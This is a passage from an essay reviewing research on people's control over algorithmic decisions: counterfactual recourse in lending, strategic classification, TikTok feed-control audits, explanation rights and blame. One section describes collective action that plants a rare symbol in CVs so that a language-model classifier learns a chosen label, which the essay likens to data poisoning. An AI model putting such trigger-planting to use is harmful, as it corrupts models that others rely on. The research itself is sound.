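The first term penalises missing the desired output, and *d* penalises changes to her file. The program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing the first term's weight *λ* each time, until the output is close enough to *y′*. Training a model uses the same kind of search but adjusts the model's weights instead of the input. Different random starting points can lead to different answers, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

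The paper suggests measuring distance by

*d(x, x′)* = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*,

where MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people differ widely on that feature. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares favours answers that change a few features and leave the rest alone, which are easier to explain.

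The choice of distance strongly affects which changes the program finds. In one test, a small neural network with 941 weights predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The program searched for changes to these inputs that would bring the prediction up to the average. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The weighted distance left the grades unchanged and gave an exam score of 34.9. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which exposes the network's bias but gives the students nothing they can act on.

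A second network estimated the risk of diabetes from eight measurements. It would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a test had been 154.3. She cannot set her insulin level directly, and the explanation leaves out what would change it. The paper acknowledges that its method uses no causal model and treats features as independent. One defence it offers is that people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. That works well for a wrong entry, which someone can correct without affecting anything else in the file, but less well for changes a person has to make in her life.

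### From a changed feature to an action

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) examine this gap between features and actions. One of their examples is a model that considers income and length of employment. Taking a better-paid job with a new employer raises an applicant's income but resets her length of employment, so, like the applicant who closed her old account to pay off a debt, she may still not get the loan. If she waits for a raise instead, her length of employment also grows, and a smaller increase in income may be enough.

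Time also matters. Suppose she could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months. If getting a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she would do better to wait. If she needs the money now and can find a better-paid job, it may be better to tell her about income.

Another assumption is that a lender can compare features by looking only at how they vary in the training data. Suppose incomes typically lie €600 a month from the median, and card balances typically lie €200 from theirs. The weighted distance then treats earning €600 more a month as no harder than paying off €200, although most people would find it much harder. An explanation also leaves out how a change would affect the rest of the applicant's life. She might take a second job to qualify for a loan and lose a benefit that depends on her income.

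Barocas and colleagues also point out that counterfactual explanations assume a monotonic model, in which more of a helpful change never hurts. If an applicant hears that earning €200 more would have been enough and then earns €500 more, only a monotonic model guarantees that she still qualifies. The explanations also assume a yes/no outcome. When a lender sets an interest rate, someone has to choose which lower rate to use as the target.

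American lenders usually explain a refusal by listing up to four main reasons, which may not be the easiest things for the applicant to change. One suggested way to find these reasons is to compare the applicant's points on each item with the average among people who only just qualified. Suppose an applicant with a missed payment and a new account scores 60. This method would list the missed payment first, because it lost her the most points. A counterfactual explanation could instead cite the new account, which might turn five years old next month and raise her score to 70. Barocas and colleagues see a use for both kinds of explanation, since people may want to know what counted against them as well as what to do next.

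Choosing the explanation gives the lender power over the applicant. The lender could steer her towards a change that mainly benefits the lender, such as opening a savings account with it. To recommend what is best for her, it would have to collect more information about her life, which would reduce her privacy. It could avoid choosing by giving her many alternatives or a tool for trying out changes, but enough answers would reveal the model.

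### When the model changes before she reapplies

Counterfactual explanations also depend on the model staying the same. Recourse is especially vulnerable to updates because the search looks for the smallest sufficient change, which leaves the applicant barely above the threshold, where updates are most likely to change decisions.

The scorecard example shows how large the effect can be. If the lender with the five-item scorecard switches to the third lender's slightly different points and keeps the threshold at 65, only three of the 32 types of applicant, or 9%, get a different decision. Two random scorecards from the Catalan prison study disagreed on the same share of people.

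Before the update, the lender gives each of the 22 types it refuses the shortest list of changes that would lead to approval, choosing at random when several lists are equally short. If they all follow this advice and reapply after the update, the new scorecard refuses 49% of them. For example, an applicant who fails on income, job and payments has only to wait until her missed payment drops out of the two-year window. That would have given her exactly 65 points on the old scorecard, but it gives her 61 on the new one.

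The 49% is specific to these two scorecards, but the cause is more general. If an update is equally likely to raise or lower the score of someone exactly at the threshold, about half of the people there will fall below it. A lender can reduce this risk by recommending a safety margin. Both scorecards approve anyone who fails only one item, so advice to get down to one failed item would still have worked after the update. But 14 of the 22 types would each have had to make one more change. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, so that it, rather than the applicant, would bear the consequences of an update.

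### Adjusting a file in advance

Recourse helps only after a refusal, whereas people who know the main factors in a decision can prepare before they apply. For example, FICO, whose credit scores many American lenders use, keeps its formulas secret but publishes the five categories of information they use and their approximate weights for the general population: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). It also explains which habits help, such as paying on time and keeping card balances low.

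This is basic functionality in practice. People know whether each of the main factors raises or lowers their score, but they cannot calculate the score, because the weights vary between people and don't show how many points a late payment takes off. Where companies publish less, people try to work out the scoring themselves. In Germany, volunteers donated their data to a project that tried to reverse-engineer the credit agency SCHUFA's score.

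Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when people have to guess a rule in this way. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules that people respond to by changing their data. A lender that expects such changes can choose a rule that still works after people have made them. But most such rules assume that people know the rule exactly. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the accuracy the lender loses when people don't know it:

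price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*).

Here *f* is the real rule and *f̂* is people's guess at it. Each err is the share of people the lender misjudges after they have adjusted their files to *f̂* in the first case and to *f* in the second.

Suppose the applicants who would repay are exactly those who start with a score of at least 55, and any applicant would find it worthwhile to raise her score by up to 10 points, but no more, to get the loan. A lender that expects this sets its threshold at 65. If it publishes the threshold, everyone who started with 55 or more will reach it and nobody else will, so the lender makes no mistakes.

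If applicants believe that the threshold is 63, which is two points too low, they stop there, and the lender refuses all the reliable borrowers who started between 55 and 65. If applicants believe that the threshold is 67, only those who started between 55 and 57 miss out, because they think the loan is beyond their reach. The others go further than necessary and get the loan. Guessing too low therefore does more damage than guessing too high by the same amount.

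The price of opacity can also be negative, because people's wrong guesses may correct the lender's mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues prove that it is positive if the share of people who get a different decision because they guessed wrong is more than twice the lender's error rate under full disclosure.

A test of the idea used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. Simulated applicants learned a rule from a sample of decisions about other people, then changed up to six features, such as their available credit and the amount they requested. Hiding the lender's rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were very small, and still by about 4 points with 4,096 examples, far more than any applicant would normally see. When applicants had little information, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified people it would have approved under full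 disclosure.

With 1,024 examples, most applicants who changed their files moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the threshold because they didn't know how far they had to go.

The records included social links between users, so the experiment could also simulate people learning from their contacts. One user would have got a loan without changing anything, but the lender had refused all but one of her contacts. This gave her such a distorted idea of the lender's rule that the changes she made led to a refusal. Another user gave up because she overestimated what a loan would require. People who had few contacts, or whose contacts had mostly been refused, were at a disadvantage unrelated to whether they would repay.

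The experiment simulated the applicants' responses and defined "qualified" as having a good risk rating from Prosper's own system, not as having repaid. It also compared secrecy only with full disclosure, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would recover by publishing the main factors, their directions and the threshold.

### Gaming and improvement

Lenders often defend secrecy by pointing to gaming, in which people change the inputs to a model without changing the outcome it is meant to predict. Ghalme and colleagues give the example of holding several credit cards when this is unrelated to repaying a loan. Improvement changes the outcome as well. An applicant who pays off debt from her wages will probably find a new loan easier to repay. If she instead clears her card the day before applying and borrows the money again a week later, the model receives the same balance but her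 finances are no better.

Barocas and colleagues see gaming as another case of the gap between features and actions. A lender names a feature with one way of changing it in mind, and the applicant changes it in a different way. Publishing a feature is therefore safest when the easiest way to change it also makes repayment more likely. By this standard, the age of an account is a poor feature to publish.

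Defending a model against gaming also burdens people who have no need to game it. In the example above, the lender raised its threshold from 55 to 65 because it expected everyone to adjust their scores. Someone who starts with 56 points would have repaid anyway, but she now needs nine more points to qualify. If the lender also keeps the threshold secret, she may raise her score and still be rejected.

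### Feed settings

Applicants usually have to change something about their lives to change a decision, whereas users of a social media feed can often tell the model directly what they want. Platforms have recently added many such controls. According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, Instagram introduced a tool for its short videos in December 2025 and has since extended it to its main feed and Explore page. The tool lists the topics Instagram has inferred that a user cares about and lets the user ask for more or less of each. TikTok has had a similar tool with topic sliders since 2024.

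Other controls let users write requests. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a test on Threads, Meta's text-based network, that lets users post a request such as "less celebrity gossip". YouTube has tried a box where people type what they want to see, and Elon Musk announced that X users would be able to adjust their timelines by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok.

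To use these controls, people only need to know where to find them and what to ask for. Using them may not change the feed, but researchers can test whether it does. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) did so for TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using accounts run by a program on simulated phones. They found a way to copy one account's viewing history to several new accounts. Because the copies started with the same history, the researchers could attribute later differences between their feeds to what each account did next, apart from some randomness in the recommendations.

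To show interest in a topic, an account searched for it, watched 25 videos, and then watched every video on that topic in its feed. Within 200 videos, the chosen topic made up 44.5% of the feed for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. In accounts that skipped every video, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting 1.5% each.

Copies of an account interested in cooking then behaved in three different ways. Each row below combines two accounts with 200 videos each.

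| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 64 | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos. The button cut it by 84%, which left it statistically indistinguishable from the share on accounts with no history. In 15 further runs covering all three topics, the button worked clearly better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video to reach it.

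The effect did not always last. Some accounts later began watching the unwanted topic again, while their counterparts continued to reject it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching received clearly more videos on the topic than its counterpart. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. For sports betting, it happened in 2 of 5 runs after skipping and 1 of 5 after using the button.

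A feed should respond this way to someone who has started to enjoy cooking videos again. The same behavior is more worrying for someone trying to stop gambling, who may want her earlier request to outweigh a few views in a moment of weakness. If those views can override the setting, it gives her little help when she most needs it.

The accounts were far more consistent than most people, rejecting every video on one topic that the program recognised and developing no other interests. Kaplan and colleagues therefore caution that real users may see different effects, and that a measurable drop may still fall short of what people expect. An earlier audit by the Mozilla Foundation found that YouTube's controls measurably affected later recommendations, but not enough to prevent unwanted videos. Neither audit tested the newer topic lists and written requests, so how well those work is still uncertain.

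User satisfaction cannot replace such tests. *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm-based services* (König, 2022) cites research which found that even controls with no effect can make users more satisfied.

### Describing oneself to a machine

König's main objection, which would apply even if the settings worked perfectly, is that users gain control over the system but learn to see themselves in its terms. To adjust a feed, a user has to turn her values into quantities the system can process, such as how much political variety she wants or how much popularity should count. König calls this "a sort of psychometric test that users administer to themselves".

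He gives the example of an assistant that searches emails for meeting requests. It can miss requests or mistake other emails for them, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Once the user can set the balance, even keeping the default commits her to a particular trade-off.

Translating values into numbers can be useful. König describes a project in which people helped design a system for distributing donated food. They had to decide, for example, whether a district's poverty should count twice as much as travel time. Some participants discovered that they had been applying their principles inconsistently, and the exercise helped them reconcile their views. König accepts that people can learn about themselves this way, but notes that most people who adjust a feed aren't looking for self-knowledge and have to examine themselves just to get what they want.

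His second concern is monitoring. Platforms already make money from what they infer about users, and a detailed set of preferences gives them more information to use. A list of topics that Instagram has already inferred mostly shows the user what the company knows, but a written request can reveal something new, such as her wish to avoid videos about alcohol or pregnancy. Written requests reduce the need to think in numbers, but they may tell the company more than a slider would.

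König also considers software that learns people's values by observing them, so they wouldn't have to describe themselves. But such software would still gather information about them, and it might mistake habits for values. If someone keeps watching videos she wishes she didn't watch, the system may learn to offer her more of them.

### Changing the data together

One person's data usually make almost no difference to a model trained on millions of records, but a group can have a large effect. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, provide a theory of how large the group has to be. They call its share of the population *α*. The members change their data according to an agreed plan, so the company trains its model on a mixture:

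*P* = *αP** + (1 − *α*)*P*₀,

where *P*₀ describes the original data and *P** the members' changed data.

In one plan, members add a harmless signal to their data so that the model learns to connect it with a result they want. For example, freelancers might put an unusual symbol in their CVs and label themselves as web developers. Success, *S(α)*, is the chance that a CV drawn from the original population gets the desired label once someone adds the symbol. If the company trains the best possible classifier on the mixture, then

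*S(α)* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × *Δ* × *ξ*.

Here *ξ* is an upper limit on the share of the original data that contains the signal. *Δ*, which is at most 1, measures how much more likely another label is than the desired one for data with the signal. The group succeeds when its members heavily outnumber the other people whose data contain the signal, so a small group can succeed if the signal is rare.

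Suppose one CV in a thousand already contains the symbol and *Δ* is 1. A group of 1% is guaranteed at least 90% success, because 0.99/0.01 × 0.001 is about 0.10. With a group of 0.1%, the guarantee falls to almost zero. If only one CV in 100,000 contains the symbol, a group of 0.01% is enough for 90%.

Members often cannot change their labels. In that case, only those who already have the desired label add the signal, and the guarantee becomes

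*S(α)* ≥ 1 − ((1 − *p*)/(*pα*)) × *ξ*,

where *p* is the lowest probability of the desired label for any kind of person in the original data. If *p* is 10% and the symbol appears in one CV in a thousand, the group needs about 9% of the population to be sure of 90% success.

Hardt and colleagues tested both plans on 29,783 CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model to identify up to ten skills in each CV, inserted a small dash every 20 words in the group's CVs, and added the same dash to all the test CVs. When the group could also change its labels, it reliably controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training CVs (0.5%).

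When members could change only their text, they needed about 10% of the CVs with the desired skill. This was 1% of all CVs for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. The model then included the desired skill in its list, but the group could not reliably get it ranked first. The group succeeded more often when the researchers trained the model for longer, or when they assigned random labels to some training data, which weakened the competing signals.

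These experiments involve a single group. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) tested what happens when two groups each insert their own symbol into CVs to get particular job labels. In some cases, a group that could achieve its goal alone lost up to 75% of its effectiveness when a second group acted at the same time. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) concludes that success depends on the groups' sizes and on how well their target labels align. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), one group can improve its own guarantee while lowering another's.

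Joint action may do the company little harm. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines it in a music recommender and finds only a marginal loss in the system's performance, while participants' recommendations were as good as before. But a hidden dash carries no information for an employer about a freelancer's skills, so if everyone used it, the skill labels would become useless. By the earlier definition this is gaming, even if the workers have a good reason for it. It also resembles data poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model through its training data. A platform might respond by removing the signal or the members.

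Members also have to trust that enough others will take part. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* notes that groups need to estimate their effect before they act, because changing their data may carry risks. Some people may prefer to let others do the work. Suppose taking part costs *c*, members gain *S(α)* and outsiders gain a fraction *γ* of that. Joining is worthwhile only if *S(α)* exceeds *c*/(1 − *γ*). If the cost is 0.3 and outsiders get half the benefit, success has to be above 60% before anyone has a selfish reason to join. Someone therefore has to organise and perhaps pay the first members.

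Borrowers could in theory use the plan that leaves labels unchanged. Members who are going to repay might all describe the purpose of their loans with the same unusual phrase, and a model trained on their records would learn to associate the phrase with repayment. But the lender may not use that text, and it finds out who repaid only months or years later. If the phrase became known, people who were not going to repay could copy it.

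### Knowledge, effort and exclusion

The four methods make different demands on people and exclude different groups.

| Method | What people need to know | Effort | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse after a refusal | Which change would succeed and how to bring it about | From correcting an error to changing jobs | People who cannot make the change, or who need the decision now |
| Adjustment in advance | The main factors, their directions and, near the threshold, how far to go | Often months or years of changed habits | People with few well-informed contacts, or too little time or money |
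| Feed settings | Where the control is and what to ask for | A few taps or a sentence, repeated if the topic returns | People who cannot find the control, and anyone whose platform offers none |
| Joint action | What data the model learns from, a rare signal, and roughly how many members the plan needs | Little for each member, much more for organisers | Isolated people, groups that are too small, and people whose data the model doesn't learn from |

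Settings require the least knowledge and effort, but they suit services meant to follow their users' preferences. A lender cannot let applicants set their own risk scores. It can, however, make the other methods easier by telling people how far they are from the threshold, checking that they can follow its advice, and honouring that advice after an update. Joint action requires the least cooperation from the company, but people must find one another and agree on what they want.

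## Whether such control is meaningful: objections and replies

An applicant who pays off a debt and then gets a loan has changed a decision without being able to predict the model. Critics doubt how much this is worth. Only objections about missing or false knowledge threaten algorithmic control itself, because people have no control if they cannot find out what to change or if what they learn is false. Someone can have real control and still lack other things that matter, such as a fair rule or a lender that answers for its mistakes.

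### Whether a lender owes anyone an explanation

Control requires information, and a lender may ask why it has to provide any. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people usually have no right to one. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right grounded in public reason (roughly, the idea that those in power must justify their rules in terms citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

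The argument seems to apply to a notice about a model's basic functionality, since such a notice is a modest explanation of a whole system. But the notice is superfluous only if applicants can learn the same things elsewhere, and a lender can produce one whenever it can test which way a feature moves the scores. Other measures may well protect fairness better. An audit can make a rule fairer, and an appeal can correct a mistake. But people who want to plan need to know which factors affect the decision, and neither measure would tell a student which courses to take.

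Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to secure something important, for example when nothing else would catch an unjustified decision. They consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. But suppose a lender makes a million decisions and one in a thousand contains an error that only an explanation would expose. A thousand people then need explanations, and the lender can't explain only their decisions because it doesn't know who they are. Whether it should explain every decision depends on the cost. A general notice costs about the same however many people read it, while individual explanations can be expensive.

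Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that supporters of a right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy. One could respond by demanding more justification for those other decisions too. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Vredenburgh pointed out that employers don't have to explain why they fire people. She warned that a cost-benefit analysis might simply support present practice if it ignores the moral importance of explanations.

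A lender that publishes the main factors in its decisions gives applicants some control, even if nobody has a right to an explanation. Without such a right, though, applicants cannot count on the lender to keep publishing those factors.

### When explaining costs accuracy

Vredenburgh bases her right to explanation on an interest in informed self-advocacy. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers must discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance. They conclude that a general requirement to give "thick" explanations would make decisions systematically worse, so self-advocacy alone cannot justify it. They think legality, fairness and trust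 can still justify thick explanations in some cases.

The conflict could arise in hiring. A manager may notice that a candidate's unusual mix of experience suits a job better than anything she had thought to ask for. If she had to announce every criterion beforehand and apply no others, anyone could check her decision, but she would have to pass over the best candidate. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar trade-off in AI systems. GOV-1, an imaginary hiring algorithm that Vaassen describes, fits the pattern because it is accurate but opaque.

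Knowing only the direction of an effect avoids much of this conflict. A tester can verify that lower debt helps almost every applicant. Very different models share that property, so the lender can publish the finding and still use its most accurate model. Publishing it does not make the decisions less accurate, apart from any gaming it encourages.

However, such control requires a useful direction, which may not exist in open-ended settings. Suppose a tester adds an exchange year to 3,000 applications for GOV-1, and the score rises for 55% of them and falls for 45%. This finding is reliable and verifiable, but almost useless to a student deciding whether to go abroad. Dividing the applicants may help. If half of them want foreign-service posts, the exchange might raise the score for 90% of that half and only 20% of the rest, which gives both groups something to act on. But if the effect depends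 on a dozen other features at once, any statement precise enough to guide the student is nearly as long as a thick explanation.

Planning also takes time, and a decision-maker who is still discovering the criteria will revise them. If an employer promises a first-year student that an exchange will still count when she graduates, it cannot drop that criterion even if exchanges turn out to have nothing to do with good work. The promise may therefore reduce accuracy, even though originally stating the criterion did not.

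This objection can show that people lack meaningful control over particular systems. In lending, where debts and missed payments usually affect decisions in the same direction for nearly everyone, people can keep a good deal of influence without a detailed explanation. With a system like GOV-1, they may have almost no influence unless the employer accepts a less flexible model.

### Causes without reasons

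In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people have reason to want. Taylor assumes that naming a difference-maker, a factor without which an event would not have happened, at least partly explains the event. Which difference-maker is useful depends on what the person asking wants to do with the explanation.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a mortgage because she lacks a long-term loan history. Knowing this may be enough if she only wants to do better next time. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts. The bank might treat it as evidence of responsible borrowing, or might use it only because it correlates with wealth, which would reinforce existing inequality. Taylor calls an account of an agent's own motives a reason explanation.

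Taylor then argues that such explanations may be unavailable. People may be unable to identify a complex system's difference-makers reliably. The system may also have no reasons to give, so asking for them may make no more sense than asking a cloud why it rained. The company behind the system may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Finally, taking the demand seriously would mean scrutinising banks, schools, hospitals and police forces far more closely than anyone scrutinised the actuaries and bank managers who used to make these decisions. Taylor therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing why it does.

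Only the argument about difference-makers threatens control. An applicant can build a loan history without knowing why the bank values it, and Taylor agrees that naming the relevant factors can protect the applicant's autonomy even if it reveals nothing about wider social harm. Taylor adds that people can benefit from an explanation even when they cannot change the result. If a health insurer rejects someone because of an existing illness, that person can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

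Taylor treats it as an open empirical question whether complex systems can provide difference-making explanations. A lender can often find out whether one proposed change would affect the decision for one applicant by running an altered file through the model, even if nobody understands how the model works internally. But the applicant needs the lender's cooperation to run this test.

Information about outcomes alone gives an applicant much less to act on. Suppose published figures show that a lender approves 40% of self-employed applicants and 70% of employees with similar repayment records. A regulator has grounds to investigate, but a self-employed baker still doesn't know what to change. If the figures also show that another lender approves 65% of self-employed applicants, she at least knows where to apply. Taylor acknowledges that a full proposal would have to show how information about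 outcomes can protect autonomy.

In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl look instead at how decision-makers treat the people they judge. They argue that decision-makers owe these people duties of consideration, both epistemic (about what decision-makers believe) and practical (about what they do). Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and such violations are a strong reason against using opaque systems.

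A lender may not know whether its network refused an applicant because of her finances or because of a quirk in old records. A test may show that she would have got the loan with €3,000 less debt. She can act on that, but the lender still doesn't know whether it had a good reason to refuse her. Telling her how to succeed next time gives her control, but it doesn't make up for failing to consider her properly this time.

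### Who takes the blame

When a lender tells applicants what to change, others may start to blame the applicants for being refused. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, examine this danger for explanations given after a decision. They begin with the "responsibility gap", the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a system that learns and acts on its own, because its makers may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility normally requires.

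Lima and colleagues fear that explanations may widen the gap, though many people hope they will close it by making it possible to trace a decision back to the humans behind it. A system that appears to give reasons can look like an agent that deserves blame itself. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. An explanation can also make the people being decided about appear to control an algorithm when they don't, so that a refusal looks like their own fault. Designers who want to avoid responsibility could exploit either mistake.

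An experiment described earlier supports part of this criticism, since SHAP explanations made people feel able to change an outcome without significantly improving their ability to do so. Researchers can detect explanations that give people only a feeling of control by letting people act on them and measuring whether they get the result they want.

True information can also shift blame unfairly. With the five-item scorecard, lowering a high debt still leaves eight of the 14 refused types of applicant without a loan. If the lender answers complaints by pointing to its published advice, applicants of those eight types look careless, even though following the advice would not have been enough. Some applicants of the other six types may not have had the money to follow it.

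Pamuk makes a similar criticism of governments that tell people what they should have done differently. In 2020, after the pandemic forced the UK to cancel A-level exams, the government used an algorithm to assign grades based partly on each school's past results. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were downgraded the most. Pamuk argues that if students had received individual advice and been able to improve their predicted grades over time, those whom the system treated most unfairly would have had to work even harder. Nobody would have learned from the advice that the system disadvantaged schools like theirs.

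A defender of control can reply that a person's responsibility for her own choices does not cancel the institution's responsibility for its rule. Someone who knew that debt counted and could easily have paid it off bears some responsibility for being refused a loan, but the lender is still responsible for counting debt, for the points it awards and for any mistakes. The lender can accept this responsibility in advance, as some makers of self-driving cars have done for accidents their cars cause. For example, it could promise compensation to anyone who follows its advice and is still refused.

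That reply depends on lenders making such promises. Lima and colleagues call for interpretable systems and binding regulation, rather than goodwill, to stop designers from escaping responsibility. Their argument about blame shows that control needs these safeguards. Their argument about illusion refutes any claim of control based on an untested explanation.

### Explanations from an opponent

A lender may also have an interest in giving an unhelpful explanation. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds software to detect skin cancer wants the doctors who use it to understand it. A bank that refuses a customer has less reason to be open, because she might use the explanation to challenge the decision as discriminatory.

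Their criticism concerns software that explains single decisions by a finished model. Such models often use dozens or hundreds of features, and a result can usually be explained in more than one way. The bank can choose the explanation that suits it, and outsiders may be unable to detect this.

The scorecard shows how a lender can do this without lying. An applicant with a low income and one missed payment scores 50 and is refused. A higher income would have raised her score to 70, and a clean payment record would have raised it to 80, so either change would have got her the loan. Suppose the "missed" payment was the lender's billing error. The lender then has an incentive to tell her about her income and leave out the payment. If she asks someone to check the lender's statement against the model, they will find that it is true.

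The law could require the lender to list all the smallest sets of changes that would have succeeded. For this applicant, the list has only two entries. But if a model has 30 yes/no inputs and no single change is enough, there are 435 possible pairs of changes. A list of all the successful pairs could be too long to read, and someone would again have to choose which ones to show her.

Giving everyone the same information beforehand limits this kind of manipulation, because the lender doesn't yet know who will complain or about what. The lender could still leave out a feature that might look discriminatory, so an auditor with access to the model would have to search for omissions. Bordt and colleagues also favour testing decisions directly over testing their explanations. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the operator of an opaque model any discretion has to forbid such models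 and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

The applicant with the billing error also needs more than an explanation of the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people who contest decisions need other kinds of evidence, and that decision-makers are responsible for the accuracy of the data they use. In her case, the payment record is the decisive evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses the work of the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, who similarly think that an accurate account of what influenced a decision is meaningful only if the person can use it to contest, correct or object.

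Bordt and colleagues give good reason to distrust control that depends on an opponent's unverified claims. Their objection is weaker when the applicant can inspect her own data and an independent tester can run the model.

### Control over a file and control over the rule

So far the applicant has been trying to change her own result. Strandburg (2019) observes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* that the legal debate has focused mainly on explaining decisions to the people they are about, and that some scholars criticise this focus because the public has a stake too.

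Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. By this definition, an applicant who learns how to satisfy a lender has not reduced the lender's power over her. Software can also concentrate power. Lazar's example is the chief executive of the company behind COMPAS, who could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the company's engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness.

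Lazar argues that those who govern others must do so legitimately and with proper authority, though he does not think that power is always bad. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to find out whether those in power meet these standards, which he calls the publicity requirement. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the political community as a whole. Lazar thinks these duties complement the individual right that Vredenburgh defends.

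Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, want institutions to justify their choices to someone who can punish them if the justification is inadequate. In their view, explaining the rules matters only if it helps to justify them. Institutions would have to justify how they design a system as well as how they use it, including their commercial or policy aims. Gillis and Simons doubt that individuals with little information or expertise can hold institutions to account in this way, and look mainly to regulators with the necessary knowledge, resources and powers. With a regulator as the audience, disclosure before any decision is more valuable, because a regulator may be able to use technical details that would be useless to an applicant.

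Pamuk gives the clearest example of control that people might be better off not needing. In 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those the tool identified. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk imagines the government telling a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa. Other students could then avoid those phrases and keep their visas. They would have more power over the outcome, but only by giving up their freedom of speech, and the government would have more power over them.

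More accurate information would not solve this problem, since it would only help students censor themselves more precisely. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's recommendations reinforce the patterns it relies on and make the algorithm harder to reform. König was similarly concerned that feed settings lead users to see themselves in a system's terms.

The visa case is also a problem for the definition of algorithmic control, which requires people to influence outcomes in line with their goals. A student who wants both to stay in the country and to speak freely has little control if she can do one only by giving up the other. Anyone who claims that a system leaves people in control therefore has to consider what those people would have to give up to make the changes available to them.

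Pamuk proposes that officials provide a "system-level justification", which explains a system's purpose, the choices behind its design, and who gains or loses from it. For the visa tool, officials would have to explain how they define support for terrorism and how they weigh wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser. In the A-level case, the government explained how its wish to limit grade inflation had shaped the algorithm, so the public could connect particular choices with the unfair results. After protests, the head of the exams regulator resigned, and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant.

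Pamuk uses this case to criticise Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the A-level algorithm, which followed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. On Pamuk's reading, it met Lazar's procedural criteria, yet the public judged it unfair because it favoured private schools over state schools. Pamuk concludes that citizens need to be able to argue about the standards themselves as well as check whether a system meets them.

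Openness alone doesn't guarantee such an argument. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, published much of the data and methodology behind a tool that estimates which children are at risk of maltreatment, and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and Pamuk complains that officials have not publicly justified the tool's aims and trade-offs to the families it affects most.

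Individual control is therefore not enough. Students could not have made the A-level rule fair by adjusting their own files, however skilfully they did it. But public control cannot replace individual control either. Someone who needs a loan this month cannot wait for a hearing, and a majority may be content with a rule that works badly for her. The same information can sometimes support both kinds of control. If a lender discloses that certain postcodes lower an applicant's score, few people can move house in response, but the residents of those postcodes can campaign together against the rule.

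### Trust after the decision

Kim and Routledge argue that individuals have a claim to an explanation, and that neither advance notice nor public justification would satisfy it. On their account, a person who consents permits another party to do something to her under a certain explanation. For a loan applicant, that explanation is the notice of what data the lender will collect and how it will use them. But companies often reuse data in ways nobody could have predicted when she agreed. Her consent is therefore incomplete unless she has some assurance that she can trust the company. Kim and Routledge argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards is uniquely able to help provide that assurance.

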